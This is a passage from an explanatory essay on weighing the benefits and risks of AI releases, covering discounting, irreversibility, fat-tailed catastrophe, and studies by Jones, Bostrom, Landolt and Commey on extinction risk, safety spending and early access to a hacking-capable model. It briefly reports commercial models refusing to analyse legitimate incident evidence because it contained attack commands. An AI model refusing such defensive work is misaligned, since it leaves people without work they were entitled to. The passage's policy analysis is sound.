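| Discount rate | None within the year | Value choice, informed by interest rates and growth |

The risk study supplies the count of harms and the chance of catastrophe. If it doesn't establish whether that chance is above or below 1 in 17,000, even a perfect benefit study won't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Perfect risk data wouldn't be enough either, because the result also depends on how much weight ordinary harms are given. Doubling that weight removes the whole surplus of benefits over harms, even with no chance of catastrophe.

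The discount rate can also reverse the result. If the trillion-dollar loss comes 50 years after the release, the expected loss of $100 million has a present value of about $23 million at 3% and $3 million at 7%. The chatbot then passes at either rate, although it failed when the loss was assumed to come within the year.

Deliberately cautious risk estimates can also reverse the result. If assessors reported 90 added harms instead of 30 to be safe, the harms would cost $180 million and the chatbot would have a net cost of $60 million, even without a catastrophe.

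### Harm that nobody can undo

An expected-value calculation assumes that a decision is final, but a developer can often wait and learn more. Suppose the developer considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the release adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, so the chatbot is worth −$40 million a year, or it adds none and the chatbot is worth +$60 million a year. A year of research would show which is true. The table compares three plans over two years, without discounting.

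| Plan | First year | Second year | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now, which nobody can reverse | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Wait a year, then release only if safe | $0 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Release now on the developer's own servers, then withdraw if dangerous | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |

The best plan here is to release the chatbot in a way that the developer can reverse, unless the catastrophe would be so bad that even one year of exposure to the risk is too much. Publishing the weights has a positive expected value, but waiting is better because it keeps open the option of never releasing a dangerous model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that once a model's weights are widely available, its developer can't take back the copies.

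Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something in the meantime, and delay may also do irreversible damage. Releasing the chatbot later does not restore the health of patients it would have helped to see a doctor in time. Economists face the same difficulty with climate change, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time and society can't easily recover the money it spends on replacing power stations.

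### Putting a price on life

Many people reject cost-benefit analysis because it puts prices on things they think have none. *Pricing the Priceless* (Ackerman and Heinzerling, 2002) makes this argument about environmental regulation. It argues that life, health and nature are not commodities, so an analyst who prices them misrepresents why people care about them. It also objects that discounting trivialises harm to future generations, that totals don't show who is harmed, and that analysts tend to leave out effects that have no price. Analysts sometimes substitute another price instead, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when it had none for non-fatal bladder cancer and used one for chronic bronchitis.

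Defenders of putting a price on harm reply that every decision already implies one. A developer that pays $3 million for a safeguard that prevents one serious harm, but refuses to pay $5 million to prevent the next, has in effect valued preventing a harm at between $3 million and $5 million. Stating the price lets other people criticise it, and applying the same price per harm to every safeguard prevents more harm for the same money. The defenders are right that a society with limited resources can't avoid such choices. But an implied price may reflect only the size of a budget, so it shouldn't be treated as evidence of what a life is worth.

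Analysts can also calculate a break-even value instead of assigning a dollar value to each harm. The chatbot in the example brings $120 million of net gains and 30 added harms, or $4 million of net gains per added harm. People should favour the release if they think preventing a serious harm is worth less than $4 million, and oppose it if more. Decision-makers can debate this threshold without first agreeing on the value of a life.

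The objection is stronger when a harm violates somebody's rights, but an analyst can apply fixed limits to such cases before adding up anything.

A cost-benefit analysis also tends to leave out effects that have no price. For example, a chatbot might gradually make doctors worse at diagnosis, and if nobody can say what that would cost, it counts as zero in the total. An analyst can list such effects next to the total, but readers will remember the total. The only real remedy is to avoid presenting the total as the answer when important effects are missing.

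### Losses that overwhelm the sum

Even an analyst who is comfortable with prices faces a further problem, because the worst outcomes may dominate the sum. The trillion-dollar catastrophe in the example was an arbitrary choice, and worse ones are possible. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a $10 trillion loss is a tenth as likely, and a $100 trillion loss is a tenth as likely again. Each adds $100 million to the expected loss, so the total depends on how many of the larger losses the analyst includes. If each tenfold larger loss were only a hundredth as likely as the one before, the three would add $100 million, $10 million and $1 million, and the analyst could leave out even larger losses without missing much.

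Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the economics of climate change may resemble the first case. Scientists can learn very little from experience about extreme outcomes that have never happened. This uncertainty gives the distribution of outcomes a *fat tail*, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. Under Weitzman's assumptions, it falls more slowly than the damage to people's welfare grows, so the expected loss has no upper limit, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

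To get a finite answer, the analyst has to decide how bad the worst outcome can be, and the result depends strongly on that decision, as a formula that Weitzman uses shows. Suppose society's welfare is 1,001 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's consumption is 1. Welfare today is then 1,000, and it falls to zero if civilisation collapses. A 0.5% chance of collapse reduces expected welfare to 995. Living safely on a sixth of today's consumption would also give 1,001 − 6 = 995, so society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk.

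The 1,001 reflects how much worse a collapse would be than becoming poorer. If the analyst replaces it with 101, which is closer to how people value their own lives, society should give up only 33%, even though the risk is still 0.5%. Weitzman admits that nobody knows the true number.

Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, which no real society would do. Another is that the tail is extremely fat, since an ordinary fat tail is not enough. To check this, Nordhaus looked at how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe declines were fairly common, especially in poor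 countries, but the very worst were too rare to produce an infinite expected loss, unless people dislike risk much more than economists normally find.

Nordhaus also pointed out that if there is an upper limit to the possible damage, the expected loss is finite. Weitzman had anticipated this. An upper limit makes the expected loss very large instead of infinite, but the analyst still has to choose the limit, and the result is sensitive to that choice. Nordhaus is right that the dismal theorem is no reason to give up on cost-benefit analysis in general, but Weitzman is also right that a finite answer can be nearly worthless as a guide.

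Weitzman and Nordhaus both mention AI only in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids. Their dispute is harder to settle for AI than for climate change, because Nordhaus could use ice cores and economic history to estimate how bad climate change might get. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so any upper limit on the damage would be mostly a matter of opinion.

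Nordhaus also points out that an asteroid too large for anyone to deflect makes no difference to policy, however terrible the collision would be. Likewise, if a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not a developer releases a chatbot, it cancels out when comparing the two choices. The analysis should count only how much the release raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe. That change is smaller than the total chance, but not easier to estimate. Someone who can't say whether the total chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 will struggle to say how much one product changes it.

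An analyst can at least test whether extreme losses determine the result. Nordhaus describes how planners might decide how far from a fault line to allow buildings. They could start with the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then consider the worst in a thousand years, and so on. If the safe distance settles at about 100 metres, the planners can ignore even rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no distance is best.

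The same test works for the invented chatbot. Suppose that the trillion-dollar loss has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and that each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely. Including each loss then lowers the net value by $10 million. After four steps, the net value has fallen from $60 million to $20 million, and the largest loss included is $1,000 trillion, which is more than all the household wealth in the world. The chatbot still passes, so the analyst can recommend it with some confidence, at least if money captures what people would lose. If the trillion-dollar loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chatbot fails at the first step and does worse at every later one. If nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, the analyst should report both results instead of averaging them.

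## Attempts to weigh the benefits and risks of advanced AI in numbers

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones examined whether the growth that advanced AI might bring is worth a chance of human extinction, and reported several results side by side. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper the following year. Other researchers have since calculated how much to spend on reducing that chance, when to launch superintelligence, and how a company should release a model that is good at hacking.

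### Growth against extinction

Jones asks how long society should keep using powerful AI if it makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. At a typical US value of $10 million per life, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings growth worth 10% of consumption and an expected loss worth 6% (1% × 6). Society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, when the expected loss equals the gain.

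How soon society should stop using the AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

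If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever γ is, because the first year brings an expected loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%. The threshold is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish between them.

In a second version of the calculation, Jones works out the highest chance of extinction that would still be worth accepting, instead of choosing a level of risk beforehand. This version assumes that society faces the danger once, when it adopts the AI.

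| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk. On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's consumption has a value of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Risking 6 to get 7 is worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything is below 1 in 7, or about 14%. Consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

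Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. So for anyone who thinks γ is 2 or more, AI's medical benefits matter much more than its economic ones.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With unlimited consumption and γ = 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not improve health, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of future people also count for more.

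Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added it, but corrected the results in August 2025 because of an error in the code. The program had returned solutions that were better than nearby ones but not necessarily the best overall, and this hid cases in which pausing was best.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks the narrower, easier question of how much of its income society should spend on making it safer. The benefits of AI hardly affect the calculation, just as they don't affect a developer's decision about a precaution that doesn't reduce them.

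If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

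Jones also ran the calculation 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in a third of them. The zeros occur because spending is worthwhile only if, roughly, the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of removing the risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). With these values the product is 3. It would be 0.3 if the chance of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, and 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, so in either case society should spend nothing.

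What makes the recommendation doubtful is probably the uncertainty about how much a billion dollars would improve safety, not the risk itself. For the risk, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, but there is no comparable evidence on the effect of spending.

### When to launch superintelligence

Longer lives dominate the calculation that Bostrom (2026) presents in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for earlier work on existential risk, counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, compared with never launching it, raises their life expectancy if the chance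 *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A more realistic choice is how long to delay the launch while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses about 2% of people. The best delay is therefore short, about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points and loses little more than 1% of people who would have survived an immediate launch, so the best delay is over nine years.

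These answers change when people care less about years far in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching. Bostrom also considers scenarios in which safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of them, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He assumes the rates of progress in each scenario.

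The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach in *Full speed ahead!*, mainly because it leaves out future generations, what people actually want, and whether they consent. The first omission is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that humanity's survival is also worth 100,000 years of future people's lives for each person now alive, with or without superintelligence. Launching it then requires

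(1 − *x*) × 101,400 > 100,040

and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 1.3%. The 100,000 is arbitrary, but someone who expects humanity to last for many thousands of years could easily defend a larger number. Superintelligence might also protect future people from other dangers, which would raise the limit again.

Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Calculating average life expectancy can't resolve this objection, because an average doesn't show how people's interests conflict. As Bostrom points out, people who are old or ill would gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting.

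Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself imply any policy, and he leaves the interests of future people to later work. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would still quote it as a general case for acceleration. The reply was that ethics is complicated and examining one part at a time can help. That defends the paper well as philosophy, but a government that used the 97% figure would be making a decision about everyone's descendants with a formula that gives them no weight.

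### Giving defenders a head start

Decisions about releasing a model involve smaller stakes and more evidence. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, studied a laboratory with a new model that can find software flaws, which defenders could repair and attackers could exploit. The laboratory can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers can get it, or keep it from both.

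If attackers and defenders get a new model at the same time, attackers have the advantage because they have less to do. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 31% chance each week of finding a given flaw, and then a 26% chance each week of working out how to exploit it. An attack therefore takes an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to prepare. A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, and everyone takes another 9 weeks to install it. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, an attack takes about 12 weeks to prepare, so the defender tends to ship the patch first.

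Landolt and colleagues examined four steps from one model to a more capable one. For each step, they drew 150 sets of capabilities at random from the range of their estimates and found the best release plan for each set. Giving defenders early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step, reaching 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. Their main calculation for that step gave a best head start of 24 weeks, but it has two flaws that need to be fixed.

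These percentages are not the probability that early access is right. The draws vary the capabilities but not the structure of the contest or the cost of delay, and the capabilities are themselves estimates by GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues had it play five security experts, gave it test results and the developers' descriptions of each model, and asked for weekly success rates. Only the speed at which people install patches comes directly from published data.

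Landolt and colleagues represent most of the benefit of a public release with a single number, the loss from each week's delay, which has to cover everything that ordinary users would have done with the model. They had no data on it. They tried a range of values and chose 0.05 for their main results, on a scale where one fully exposed flaw does damage of 1 a week. At that value, the 24-week head start causes a loss of 1.2 and improves the defenders' position by 3.48. If the weekly loss were 0.145, about three times as much, that head start would be no better than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be better. They report that some early access remained best for the step to Mythos Preview at every weekly loss they examined.

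In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. There was evidence of both the model's benefits and its dangers. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated break-in to a computer network from start to finish.

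Anthropic's choice matches the calculation on giving early access but not on how long it should last. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced on June 9 that it was releasing a model of the same class for general use, roughly two months after the restricted release and so less than half of the 168 days in the calculation. However, the new model had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, an option that Landolt and colleagues left for future work. They also warn that their result shows which kind of release is best, not precisely how long the head start should last. The agreement on early access is not an independent test of their calculation, because they made it after the programme had begun and discuss the programme in the paper.

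### When attackers have other sources

A head start works only if attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) centers on whether they can. A well-funded criminal group might steal a model, use a foreign one or buy access through an intermediary. A small hospital probably can't do any of these, so withholding a model may delay the hospital more than the criminals.

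Commey's formula for the chance that defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute, and before public release, is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and even an endless one would succeed only 1 time in 9. If the head start is the only benefit of a delay and every delay costs something, the best delay shrinks to zero as attackers find substitutes faster and faster.

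The UK institute reported in July 2026 that the best downloadable models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 168-day head start, or about five and a half months, might therefore end around when attackers could download a comparable model. Commey cautions that the gap between release dates doesn't measure how long a particular attacker needs.

Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders who have access to them. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an autonomous agent. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model run on its own computers.

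Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, downloadable weights with safeguards, and downloadable weights with few restrictions. With the main set of inputs, giving defenders access 1.72 years before the public is slightly better than releasing safeguarded weights immediately. In 2,048 other combinations of inputs, safeguarded weights are best in 44%, early access in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. All the inputs are illustrative, and these percentages depend on how widely Commey varies the inputs. Controlled access is best in 8% of cases when the ranges are narrow and in 32% when they are wide.

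The calculation can't tell a company which policy to choose, but it does indicate what the company should find out. Commey recommends that a release memorandum should:

- state the period that the decision covers
- list the groups it affects, including attackers
- give each group's chance of getting the capability with and without the release
- present the evidence on how far each group would turn access into harm or protection
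- say what would reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model, a large fall in running costs, users removing the safeguards, or defenders failing to deploy the protection they promised

Separate studies of risk and benefit would need a shared plan close to this one. One team could study the attackers and another the defenders, because the memorandum fixes the period and the groups for both.

### A government decision without a formula

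The US government weighed the benefits and risks of open-weight models mostly in words. President Biden asked for advice on these models in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency compared the benefits of open weights, such as competition and independent research, with their marginal risk. It concluded that the evidence wasn't strong enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to act.

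The agency responded reasonably to the uncertainty without assigning a value to anything. But a policy of waiting for evidence depends on someone gathering it. Two years later, Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how much harm would come from attackers who would be capable only because of a public release, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

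Policy changed before those measurements existed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. According to Commey, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models and wider access to computing power, and calls for stricter enforcement of controls on advanced chips. A memorandum of June 2026 also allows national security agencies to adapt open models when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit their work.

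### Where the numbers came from

Most of the inputs that could reverse these results are assumptions.

| Calculation | Inputs from other studies | Inputs assumed or chosen | What could reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth and extinction | Value of life, past growth | Risk, growth and medical gains from AI | A yearly risk above 1.7% instead of below it |
| Jones on safety spending | Value of life, with surveys as a guide to the risk | Effect of spending | Spending that achieves little |
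| Bostrom on timing | Present death rates | Initial risk, safety progress, success in stopping ageing | Giving weight to future people |
| Landolt and colleagues on early access | Speed of installing patches, test results that GPT-5.1 converted into rates | Cost of delay, number of flaws | Costly delay, or attackers with another source |
| Commey on release policies | None | All | Different ranges for the inputs |

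When the chance of catastrophe does come from a separate study, it is usually an opinion survey. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when rival countries would choose to pause the development of superintelligence, uses a risk of 15%, a judgment based on the surveys it cites. In some of these, 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an earlier one put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Such surveys show that many experts take the danger seriously, but they can't be used to distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, as Jones's first calculation requires.

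There is even less evidence for the benefits. None of the figures for 10% growth, 1,400-year lives or the weekly loss from delay came from a study. Trials of medical chatbots and surveys of what users would pay measure the benefits of existing products, and there is no established way to extrapolate from them to a technology that might end ageing.

The calculations therefore don't settle whether or when to build superintelligence, but they do show which disagreements matter. If two people agree that γ is at least 2, they have little reason to argue about whether AI will make the economy grow by 10% or by far more, because even unlimited consumption would justify little extra risk. It would be more useful for them to discuss medicine and future generations.

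The calculation of safety spending supports a firmer conclusion, since spending at least 1% of GDP is best over most of the range Jones considers. The case for giving defenders early access to a model like Mythos Preview is also fairly strong, provided that attackers have no good substitute. Researchers could measure much of what remains uncertain about early access. Project Glasswing's partners could record when they received the model, when they found each flaw, and when their users had installed the fix. The next laboratory to plan a head start could then use those dates instead of GPT-5.1's estimates of how quickly defenders work.
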